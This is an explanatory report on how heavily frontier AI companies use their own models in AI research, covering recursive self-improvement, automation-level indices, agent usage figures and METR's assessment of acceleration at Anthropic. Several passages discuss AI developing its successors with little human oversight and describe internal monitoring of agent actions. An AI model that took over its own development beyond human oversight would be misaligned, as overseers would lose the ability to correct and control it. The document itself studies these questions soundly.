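# How heavily frontier AI models are used in AI research, and what "geniuses in a datacenter" would require

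## What is disputed and what the terms mean

Companies that develop large AI models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, use those models to help build the next ones. The models write software, run experiments and help interpret the results, while the companies' engineers and scientists direct them. This is the automation of AI R&D, the research and engineering that makes AI systems more capable, cheaper or safer. The dispute concerns frontier models, which are the most capable models at a given time, released or not. Examples are Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which the research institute Epoch AI tested on its own office work in November 2026.

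Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the current name for a process in which AI speeds up the development of later AI, which then speeds up the development of the AI after that. In its full form, people contribute nothing to the process. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in the 1960s that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

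People dispute whether the present use of models has much to do with Good's machine. One side claims that frontier models already do a large share of AI R&D. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* makes this claim most forcefully. Its best-known figure is that Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026, but the stronger part of its case is an argument about how AI advances. The essay argues that big ideas, such as the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, come years apart. In between, researchers make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Claude now does this kind of work well, so people still supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method. Even if Claude never learns to choose good goals, Anthropic argues, a researcher who only has to choose them can steer far more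 work than before.

People who hold the opposing view accept most of the facts but deny their importance. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the RAND research organisation, notes that several leading companies report that AI generates most of their new code, yet no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor. People pick the problems, correct the work and judge the results. Researchers call the skill this takes "research taste", and Anthropic agrees that people are still better at it.

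*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) records a further argument from an expert workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025. The tasks that agents take over early may differ in kind from those that remain, because they are unusually easy to describe and grade. If so, fast progress on the early tasks brings the company sooner to the point where progress stalls, and is no evidence that agents will get past it. In Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, went further, saying that a system that really improved itself would also have to improve its training and hardware, and test itself exhaustively in the real world.

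Anthropic has a financial stake in the answer. When Salvaggio wrote in November 2026, the company was about to sell shares to the public and hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. This doesn't make its account false, but it is a reason to look for outside checks.

### How a frontier model is built

A frontier model is a neural network. Its developers first train it to predict text from a very large body of data (pre-training), then train it further to follow instructions, reason and use tools (post-training), and then run the finished model for users (inference). Some work, such as writing code for experiments, occurs in all three stages. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) sorts the work by the research cycle instead. The name refers to O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 American occupations and their tasks, which economists use to study automation. O\*NET is far too coarse for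 classifying AI research work. Epoch's version has more than sixty tasks in six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate.

Suppose a company wants its next model to be better at fixing software bugs. Someone has to decide whether a post-training recipe that worked on a small model is worth an expensive run on a large one. If it is, a scientist designs the experiment by choosing which variants of the recipe to compare and which benchmark (a standard set of test problems with a fixed scoring method) to compare them on. An engineer then builds what the experiment needs, especially the training code and the simulated software projects on which the model will practise.

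The run comes next, and someone monitors it and fixes problems as they emerge. This phase also includes keeping large clusters of chips working and the service to users stable. When the run ends, a scientist analyzes the result. For example, the score may have risen because the model learned to repair software, or because the test problems had leaked into the training data. Finally, someone writes a memo on the finding, and the people who read it decide what to try next.

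Epoch AI also grades each task by how far current AI automates it. These grades, called automation levels, distinguish between doing the work and being in charge of it.

| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Everything |
| 1 | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing of text | The same work as before |
| 2 | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive most of it and review everything |
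| 3 | Does large chunks under close direction | Make the decisions and join the pieces |
| 4 | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervise, correct the course and approve |
| 5 | Completes the task from end to end | Little or nothing |

Even if a company reached level 4 on every one of the sixty-odd tasks, the critics' claim would still be literally true, because people would still supervise, correct and approve the work. Epoch's researchers also call the grades quite subjective and warn that AI systems might make progress in ways that no list of human tasks covers. For example, agents that exchange information in some other way may not need memos.

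A simpler distinction is between engineering and research. The eight AI researchers Epoch AI interviewed in 2024 differed widely on how much automation to expect, but all thought engineering tasks would drive it over the following five years. The fact that models write code is therefore consistent with both high and low forecasts. It is harder to say where engineering stops. Toner and colleagues list interpreting unexpected results among a research scientist's tasks, yet a few lines later they class "analyzing results" as closer to an engineer's work. Both placements are reasonable, because analysis includes routine work, such as plotting a curve, as well as judging whether to believe the result, and one person often does both in the same hour.

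### Terms for use, speed and ability

An *agent* is a model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a code editor, a file system or a browser, to carry out a multi-step task. For example, if a user reports that training jobs keep crashing, an agent reads the logs, changes one setting, restarts a job, checks the result and moves on to the next setting.

*Uplift* is the amount of work a person or team gets done with AI divided by the amount they would have done without it. A researcher who completes six experiments in a month with AI, but would have completed three without it, has an uplift of two. Uplift is hard to measure because nobody can observe the same month without AI. The result also depends on whether one counts extra work that nobody would have bothered to do without AI.

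*Acceleration* is how many times faster models' capabilities improve than they did in an earlier period. If a company's models gain as much in one year as they had in the previous two, the acceleration is two. Acceleration describes the models, whereas uplift describes the researchers. Uplift can cause acceleration, but so can a larger computing budget, and researchers with high uplift may work on things that do little for the next model.

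Measuring how fast capabilities improve requires a scale. A *capability index* provides one by combining many benchmarks into a single score, so that readers can compare a model strong in mathematics with one strong in programming. Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Anthropic has its own version, the AECI.

A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled person would need. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may take much more or less time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, developed the measure.

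Both scales rely on *checkable tasks*, whose results a computer can score automatically. An example is rewriting a training program to run faster while still passing the same correctness tests, with the score based on its running time. Much of AI R&D instead involves what Toner and colleagues call "messy" tasks, which have imprecise instructions, depend on a great deal of context, involve other people or changing systems, or lack a clear test of success. Messy tasks are badly underrepresented in evaluations because clean ones are easier to write and grade. Epoch AI illustrates the gap by contrasting fine-tuning a small, old language model with coordinating five projects at once in a million lines of code with no agreed criterion of success. A rising score on checkable tasks is therefore good evidence about AI's ability to do that kind of work, but weaker evidence about its ability to do messy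 work.

### The "country of geniuses in a datacenter"

The phrase "geniuses in a datacenter" comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the good that AI might do. To set a precise threshold for what he calls "powerful AI", Amodei defined it by a list of properties, which he summarized as a "country of geniuses".

The first property is that the model is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and produce difficult codebases from scratch. Amodei uses "intelligence" to mean general problem-solving, including learning, planning, creativity and reasoning.

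The model also has all the tools and interfaces available to a person who works remotely: text, sound, video, mouse and keyboard, and the internet. It can use these to order materials, direct experiments, and take or give instructions, all better than the most capable people. It has no body, but it can operate existing laboratory equipment and robots through a computer.

People can also give it tasks that take hours, days or weeks, and it does them autonomously, as a smart employee would, asking questions when something is unclear.

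The remaining properties make the system a country of geniuses rather than a single one. The computing resources used to train the model can run millions of copies of it, a number that matches the cluster sizes Amodei expected by about 2027. Each copy takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, although slow software or the physical world may limit it. Amodei based that range on 2024 systems, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps twenty. The copies can work on unrelated tasks or cooperate as people do, perhaps with some groups specially trained for particular jobs.

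In January 2026 Amodei repeated the definition almost word for word in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on AI's risks, and asked readers to picture 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate. He wrote that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's work on the next generation of models, and that it might be only one or two years from building the next generation by itself.

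*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is a related term that usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, but definitions vary a good deal. Amodei avoids the term because he finds it imprecise and loaded with science-fiction associations. A model as capable as a competent professional in every office job might well count as AGI, but it would fall short of the first property Amodei lists for "geniuses in a datacenter". The term AGI also implies nothing about how many copies of a model can run or how fast.

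An *automated coder* is a system that can take over the programming. It covers most of Epoch's "build" phase and some of "run", but may cover none of "decide". The forecasting scenario *AI 2027* therefore places "superhuman coders" before the automation of AI R&D as a whole.

Anthropic defines full RSI as a system that can design and develop its own successor with complete autonomy, which nothing in Amodei's list requires. In a footnote, he wrote that powerful AI would probably help build still more powerful AI, but he expected the effect to be smaller than many people imagine because factors other than intelligence would come to limit it. A system might also be able to run all of AI R&D and still be poor at biology or at managing a factory because it lacked data from those fields. Participants in the CSET workshop disagreed about how likely this is. *Iron Makes Iron*, a November 2026 Hyperdimensional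 post by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, complains that talk of RSI has become oversimplified. It distinguishes using AI to improve AI, a long-standing practice in the field, from letting AI control the development of its successors with little or no practical human oversight, and it describes only the second as plainly a bad idea.

Amodei's definition allows a genius in the datacenter to take assignments, as a smart employee does, so the critics' claim that people choose the problems does not by itself show that a model falls short. The definition also requires the model to direct experiments better than anyone, so it would fall short if people had to choose the problems because the model chose worse.

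### How both claims can be true

In a hypothetical laboratory, agents write all the code and people choose every experiment. Before the laboratory had agents, a researcher needed one day to choose and plan an experiment, three days to write and debug the code, and one day to interpret the result. The agents now write and debug the code in minutes. Excluding the time the experiment takes to run, the work takes two days instead of five, so each researcher completes two and a half times as many experiments.

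This laboratory uses AI very heavily. Agents write 100% of the code, and output would drop by 60% without them. But a person must still choose each experiment before it starts and judge each finding before it counts. The two sides have no reason to disagree as long as they are only describing the laboratory.

They differ on what comes next. Better coding agents can add almost no further speed, because coding already takes almost no time and the two days of human work remain. This is an instance of Amdahl's law, which says that the part of a process nobody has sped up limits the speed of the whole. To get beyond a speedup of two and a half times, the laboratory must let agents do some of the choosing and judging. Whether it can do so depends on how well they would do that work, which the usage figures don't measure. AI could write the same share of the code whether the agents would choose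 as well as the researchers, who keep the decision out of caution or habit, or would fill the computers with pointless experiments.

Toner and colleagues drew four scenarios from their workshop, and all of them can begin in this laboratory. In the first, agents take over judging and then choosing, each improvement helps produce the next, and productivity rises tenfold, then a hundredfold, then a thousandfold. In the second, agents take over just as much, but a given amount of computing and effort yields too little new progress to sustain the growth, and capabilities level off. In the third, the two days of human work remain years later and limit the overall speedup, as Amdahl's law describes. In the fourth, progress may be very fast, but researchers keep finding that it requires new kinds of work that agents cannot yet do, so people remain central.

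The workshop brought together people from frontier AI companies, government, universities and civil society for a day and a half. They agreed that the companies were already using their best models to build better ones, and most expected this to grow. They also broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and worth preparing for now, though their estimates of its likelihood varied widely. They reached no consensus on whether progress would speed up or level off.

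They also doubted that new evidence would bring the two camps together soon, because each can readily explain evidence that seems to contradict its view. In 2025 models were still clumsy with a mouse and keyboard. Those who expected slow progress took this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress blamed the software around the models, which they thought better tools would soon fix. As a more informative sign than some others, the workshop report proposes comparing how much computing a company gives to experiments designed by AI and to those designed by people, since managers who trusted their agents' research taste would let them use more. In the imaginary laboratory, AI-designed experiments get no computing. Sarma and colleagues found in October 2026 that no systematic reporting of this figure exists for real laboratories.

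## How much AI companies use their own models in research

The figures that companies report on their use of AI measure three different things. *Volume* is how much models write or run, measured in lines of code, money, hours or tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). *Breadth* is the range of research work that models are used for. *Delegation* is how much of a task a person hands over to a model instead of directing it step by step. A company can score high on one and low on another, so two people can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether it uses AI heavily.

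AI writes more than 75% of the production code at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. But in September 2026, only 11.9% of code changes involved very little human intervention. For the other 88% or so, a person had to steer the model or contribute directly. The 75% and 11.9% figures come from Google's safety report on the model Gemini 4 Argon, as cited in Tamindir's *Google, Kendi Gemini Modelleri İçin Yapay Zeka Kullanmaya Başladı*, an article from a Turkish technology site.

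The figures are compatible because they measure different things. If a model writes all 200 lines of a change and an engineer sends it back twice for correction, the lines all count toward the 75%, but the change doesn't count toward the 11.9%. An earlier staff survey at Anthropic found a similar gap. Employees reported using Claude in 60% of their work, but most said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of it.

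### Code

Anthropic's figure of more than 80% for May 2026 is the share of lines merged into its production code that its records trace to Claude. Anthropic considers this a conservative count. The tracing misses some of Claude's lines, and other software generated some of the remaining files, so people typed less than a fifth of the code. The company's leaders had put the share at 90% or more, but they also counted scripts and experimental code. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025.

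The share of code written by AI depends heavily on whose code one counts. In January 2026 Boris Cherny of Anthropic said that AI wrote 100% of his code, while a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company-wide figure was between 70% and 90%. A few months earlier, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* had disputed Amodei's claim that AI was already writing 90% of the company's code. Even 70% is well above what Fortune found elsewhere. Microsoft's chief executive had given a figure of about 30% for his company in April 2025, and a study in *Science* estimated that AI wrote about 29% of new Python functions by American programmers on GitHub.

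Anthropic's engineers are also merging more code. Lines of code merged per engineer per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, but in the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as many per day as in 2024. The company says this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. It also says it doesn't reward people for writing more lines, which removes one obvious incentive to inflate the number.

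METR (2026) considers code output difficult to map to R&D productivity, partly because, as Redwood Research points out, AI lets people generate a lot of very low-value code with little effort. In 2025 Redwood guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would probably be less than twice as productive. Some of the extra code is clearly useful. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. But no manager would have assigned an engineer to it for four years, so the fixes gave the company an improvement it would otherwise have gone without, rather than saving it four years of work. They also did more for the reliability of its service than for its next model.

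Code volume has also risen sharply outside AI laboratories. According to Anthropic, GitHub received roughly one billion commits (saved sets of changes) in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026. A large rise in a company's code volume is therefore weak evidence that it is automating AI research in particular.

### Spending and running time

OpenAI has published more about its own researchers' use of agents, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) and a follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). Both reports give daily spending per researcher, which OpenAI calculates by pricing the tokens at the rates it charges outside customers. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports the September values.

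| Daily agent use at list prices, 2026 | Mid-August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median researcher | over $600 | $1,500 | $2,400 |
| Researcher at the 90th percentile | over $7,000 | $11,000 | $23,000 |

Most of this growth is recent. According to Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, OpenAI's chart shows the median close to zero in February, at about $50 in April and about $150 in June, then climbing steeply from late July.

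The dollar amounts are based on list prices, which OpenAI doesn't pay to run its own models, so $2,400 is not what a day of agent work costs the company. Spending also rises if researchers do the same work with a more expensive model. "Researcher" here means any member of the research organization, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. The August column comes from the earlier report, and Ramez Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI updated its methodology for the later one, so the change from August to September is less certain than the change from September to October.

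Token counts have grown even faster than spending. OpenAI found that median use in its Research department grew 56-fold between November 2025 and June 2026. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* gives a 124-fold rise since December for the typical research employee. These multiples are large mostly because people used agents so little at the start. Between November and June, use also grew 32-fold in Customer Support, 27-fold in Engineering and 13-fold among the company's lawyers. Researchers were ahead of everyone else, but the whole company was moving from chatbots to agents at the same time.

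OpenAI also measures how long its agents run, in agent-workdays of eight hours. Before June 2026, its agents ran for fewer total hours than people in the research organization worked. By mid-August, agents ran 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian article on the November report, gives the latest figure as 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, up from 0.5.

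The 5.7 figure measures how long agents run, so it doesn't mean 5.7 extra researchers for every real one. It comes to about 46 hours of running time per researcher per day, which is possible only because agents run side by side. By mid-October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth were running at least sixteen. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* makes the same point about the August figure and notes that it includes subagents, which are agents started by another agent to handle part of its task. Four agents that run for two hours count as one agent-workday, whether they do four separate jobs or try four fixes for the same bug, and even if none of the fixes works.

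An hour of an agent's work does not equal a fixed amount of human work. In one case at Anthropic, Claude took about two hours to find out why a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, which would normally have taken two to three days. At that rate, one agent-workday equals eight to twelve days of human work. In another case, agents worked a total of 800 hours, or 100 agent-workdays, on a safety research problem that two people had worked on for about a week. The agents got much further than the people did, but used about ten times as many workdays.

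The average of 5.7 may also be far higher than the typical researcher's agent time. In October, the researcher at the 90th percentile spent nearly ten times as much as the median researcher. If running time is anywhere near as uneven, heavy users account for much of the average.

Outside researchers can check a small part of this. Epoch AI studied the public code repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and had three frontier models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each accepted change without AI. On a small but growing fraction of days, a contributor's accepted work would have taken such an engineer more than 24 hours. This measure is better than lines of code because it tries to estimate human effort. But the estimates come from models, and because Codex is a software product, they cover engineering and leave out most of a research scientist's work.

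### Which kinds of work

To measure how broadly its researchers use agents, OpenAI sorted the tokens those agents wrote into the categories of Epoch AI's task taxonomy. Tokens increased in every category between January and August 2026. Code for research and infrastructure dominated in January and kept growing, but technical help and monitoring training runs also grew notably. High-level planning remained a very small share of the tokens.

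Changes in researchers' behavior also show the growth in technical help from models, and they are more convincing evidence than token counts alone. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Researchers also posted fewer questions in one of the main internal support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where those questions went instead. An Anthropic employee described the same change with some regret, because people who ask Claude for help with a script no longer end up owing a colleague a small favor or becoming a little more aware of each other.

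The low share of coding-agent tokens spent on planning fits OpenAI's statement that people still set its research priorities, but it would be weak evidence for that statement on its own. A decision to stop a training run fits in one sentence, while the code for the run may take thousands of lines. Planning would therefore make up a small share of tokens even in a laboratory where agents made every decision. Researchers may also talk through their plans with an ordinary chatbot, which a count of coding-agent tokens misses. A more useful figure would be the share of all the laboratory's planning that agents do, but token counts don't measure that.

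Agents are also used in phases of the work where they often fail. OpenAI's November estimates of their success rate range from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

### Who leads the task

Epoch AI's automation levels come closer to measuring delegation, and in September 2026 Anthropic applied them to its own work to produce the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. The most important boundary at present is between levels 3 and 4 (AL3 and AL4). According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, Anthropic describes the AI as one that "collaborates" at AL3 and "leads" at AL4. Suppose an engineer wants to compare two training recipes. If she asks Claude for the data-loading code, reads it, asks for the training code, and joins the pieces herself, the task is at AL3. If she asks for the whole comparison, monitors the work, and approves the result, the task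 is at AL4.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic built the index. The company sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and arranged them in a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. It then used Claude to investigate how people carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model to assign the automation levels.

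By this measure Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work, including that 26%, was at AL3 or above, so Claude collaborated under close direction on roughly two thirds of the work. Nothing that Anthropic measured had reached AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that AL5 would include finding the problem to work on.

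Part of the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months may come from the index's use of a threshold, which can turn a gradual change in the work into a sudden jump. Suppose that, for a quarter of the tasks, engineers gave Claude five instructions per task in February and only one in August. All of those tasks could cross from AL3 to AL4, raising the index from zero to 25%, although Claude was already doing most of the work in February. The index can also stay flat while the work keeps changing, if few tasks cross the threshold.

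A more basic worry is that Anthropic's own models did the rating. Work records may show that Claude completed a migration but omit the six corrections an engineer typed along the way, which would lead a model reading them to overrate Claude's independence. A second model from the same family might well make the same mistake, so separating the investigator from the grader gives only limited protection. As a check, people who did the tasks, or outsiders who can question them, could grade a sample. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that the company plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees', which would let them do this grading.

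Even so, the index improves on Anthropic's earlier evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the AI R&D section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR's reasons included the sample size, the survey's framing, and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions. An index drawn from 15,000 recorded tasks avoids some of these problems. Anthropic can also track the index over time, and says it will publish these metrics regularly. Naam still objects that Anthropic has released less detailed data than OpenAI.

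In August about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Anthropic analyzed more than a billion agent decisions from that month, far more than its staff could read. Software checks every action before an agent carries it out, and blocked about one in 47,000. A separate system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and people see about 50 of them. Both systems look for dangerous behaviour, so these figures don't measure how carefully an engineer checks the results of her own agents. But they do show that at this scale people supervise mostly by looking at outcomes, which affects what "supervise" can mean at AL4.

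OpenAI's best-known claim about delegation is that it has an "automated research intern". In autumn 2025 it set a goal of having one by September 2026, and on 6 September 2026 it announced that, by its own measurements, it had succeeded. OpenAI defines a research intern as a system that does clearly specified research work under human direction, including some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition sets no minimum success rate and no limit on how much help the system may need. In the same announcement, OpenAI said that over the previous six months people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

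Somebody else chooses an intern's project, describes it clearly and decides whether the result is worth anything, and the milestone doesn't require an AI system to do any of that work either. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which the company also expects to work under human supervision.

Google says it has gone further in one respect, by giving agents control of part of its computing budget. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads Google DeepMind, described the arrangement on the laboratory's podcast in November 2026. *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the agents decide which experiments to run for the next Gemini model, manage the budget for them and carry them out. This is close to the sign of trust that the CSET workshop report proposed, but Google hasn't disclosed what share of the budget the agents control.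 The share matters because one percent would be a trial, while thirty percent would change how the laboratory does research. In Tamindir's account, people set the goals and decide which ideas are worth building on, so the agents seem to choose experiments within a direction set by people.

### Is volume the wrong thing to count?

The critics' argument that none of this amounts to relevant use is easier to assess in steps:

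1. The usage figures count what models produce, such as code and hours of running time.
2. What mainly limits progress toward better models is the choice of problems and the judgement of results.
3. People still do the choosing and judging.
4. Models that get better at producing things will not, for that reason alone, take over the choosing and judging.

Steps 1 to 3 lead to the conclusion that people still do the decisive part of the work, however much AI companies now use their models. Step 4 extends this conclusion to the future, so anyone who wants to dismiss the trend as well as the current figures needs that step too.

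The data support step 1 for most of the published numbers. Code shares, tokens, dollars and agent-workdays all measure volume, and Google's case shows that volume can greatly overstate how much work is delegated. But step 1 doesn't apply to Anthropic's index, which grades who leads a task regardless of how much code it produces. Critics can still question the index's graders or its threshold.

Step 2 is a claim about what causes progress, so usage data can't test it. OpenAI's description of its own research gives some reason to doubt the claim in its simple form. Researchers have to design an improvement, write evaluations and infrastructure to test it, catch bugs during training and integrate the result into a large run, and a failure at any of these points can hold up everything else. If so, a laboratory with excellent taste but unreliable infrastructure would also be stuck, and agents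 that fix infrastructure remove a constraint. OpenAI also expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more and more of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. Step 2 was therefore probably too strong when engineers wrote most of the code by hand, and it becomes more plausible as agents take over that work.

The evidence for step 3 is good, though it comes mainly from company statements, with only a little from counts. OpenAI says that people set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Anthropic found no work at AL5. But a company can hand some choices to models and keep others. When Claude tracked down the cause of the crashing jobs, it repeatedly chose which setting to test next, and nobody approved each choice. An agent at AL4 makes many such small decisions, and Google's agents apparently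 make somewhat larger ones. People still make the decisions about direction, which are far fewer.

The rise in Anthropic's index bears on step 4, where it is also easiest to overread. By the company's own measure, engineers stopped closely directing about a quarter of the work within six months, which is evidence against a stable division of labour between people and models. But a single percentage for all AI R&D doesn't separate writing code from deciding what the code is for. If the tasks that moved to AL4 were mostly coding, debugging and monitoring, a critic can accept the whole increase and still defend step 4. The critic would find it very hard to explain away the same increase in Epoch's "decide" phase.

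## Whether AI use has made AI progress faster

A critic can set the usage figures aside and look at results. If agents really did a large share of the work that matters at Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies' models ought to be improving faster than they used to. Written out, the argument has two premises:

1. If AI companies used AI heavily in the relevant sense, AI progress would be visibly faster than before.
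2. AI progress is not visibly faster than before.

If both premises are true, the companies don't use AI heavily in the relevant sense. Until recently, well-informed people believed something close to the second premise. According to the newsletter thezvi, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's team did not expect to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic.

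The word "visibly" is a problem for the first premise, because outsiders see a model only when the company releases it, and some models are never released. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that it had no plans to release. Research also takes time to make its way into a model. OpenAI's median researcher spent almost nothing on agents in February 2026, so the models OpenAI released that spring could hardly have shown the effects of heavy agent use.

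AI use can also make progress faster than it would be without AI, even if progress is no faster than before. Suppose a company's models gain 12 index points a year, but without agents the rate would by now have slipped to 8 because the easy improvements have run out. The trend line stays straight, yet agents account for a third of the year's progress. METR had a similar reason for expecting no marked acceleration. In its summary, reposted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR explains that research brings diminishing returns and that progress depends on growth in computing, so some other input would probably have to grow remarkably for progress to speed up.

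A steady trend is therefore only weak evidence against heavy use. A clear break in the trend would be stronger evidence for heavy use, if researchers could rule out other causes.

### Measuring a change of pace

A capability index turns the question into one about slopes. Put each model's score on a chart against its date, draw the best-fitting straight line through the models before some chosen date, and draw another through the models after it. Each line's slope is the number of index points gained per year, and the acceleration is the ratio of the two:

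acceleration = slope after the break ÷ slope before the break

If models gained 10 points a year before the break and 19 points a year after it, the acceleration is 1.9.

Testing for acceleration requires choosing what shape to fit to the data, and the choice affects the answer. Epoch AI has compared seven shapes on data of this kind. One is a single straight line, which means no acceleration. Another gives reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) a separate line. A third allows one bend, which is kept only if it improves the fit enough to satisfy a statistical criterion that penalises extra complexity. The other four are curves that steepen gradually, some only slightly and some exponentially. A bend and a curve may fit the same dozen models about equally well but imply very different futures. After a bend, progress continues at a new constant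 speed, whereas on an exponential curve it keeps getting faster.

Another difficulty is that going from 150 to 160 on an index may not be the same amount of progress as going from 120 to 130, because a point has no natural size. A ratio of slopes accurately compares rates of progress only if a point represents roughly the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

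METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the most direct test of the second premise so far. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The company gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficiently it had trained earlier models, internal staff surveys, figures for computing, headcount and spending on agents, and about 15 interviews with key staff. Two of Anthropic's own specialists in measuring acceleration met METR often, collected data for it and commented on the analysis. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, but AI companies give it access and tokens, which it also uses for its own research.

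The main measurement uses Anthropic's own index, the AECI. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models have risen at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). So Anthropic seems to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as it did between October 2023 and October 2025, a comparison that NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes from METR.

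METR's overall judgement is a little looser. It thinks that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The low end is below the confidence interval because the interval reflects scatter in the scores, while METR also considered that the scores might be misleading. Most of the METR staff on the project came to accept this view, though they still disagreed among themselves.

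The result depends heavily on three unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and says Anthropic finished training them in July, August–September and September–October, respectively. Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7 in the system card for Haiku 5.5 (the technical document published with the model). METR's figure is higher, at 1.9, because it added data from newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Since a few new data points can change the ratio this much, the next few could raise or lower it.

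METR says it may have overestimated the acceleration, partly because the AECI focuses on checkable tasks. It adds that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the ratio of present to past growth high even if the present rate is unremarkable. But METR may also have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months and AECI growth has at times lagged behind growth in the models' real-world effects.

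### Is AI the cause?

METR had Anthropic's training figures and is confident that faster growth in training compute, the obvious alternative explanation, did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic was already training its models with more and more compute before October 2025. If the compute behind each new model had been doubling at regular intervals, and each doubling added about the same number of index points, compute alone would have made the index rise in a straight line. For compute to make the index rise faster, the doublings would have to come closer together.

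Other possible explanations include hiring, new data or a research breakthrough. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an 80,000 Hours podcast account of METR's findings, Rodriguez says that any of these may have started the speedup but that none explains why it has lasted. METR's best guess, which it describes as very uncertain, is that AI use accounts for about 80% of today's acceleration.

If the old pace of progress is 1 and the new pace is 1.9, the increase is 0.9. If AI accounts for 80% of that increase, or 0.72, then without AI Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.18 times the old pace. AI would therefore be making Anthropic's progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be (1.9 divided by 1.18). This is a large effect for a single tool, though less than the doubling in the headlines.

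The timing fits this account poorly, because the line bends in October 2025 but Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI R&D as late as February 2026. METR allows that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. For the slope to have stayed roughly constant, those other causes would have to have faded about as fast as AI's contribution grew, which is possible but would be a bit of a coincidence. However, Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and that fully autonomous contributions still play a minor part. Such assistance could have been substantial well before Claude led much of the research.

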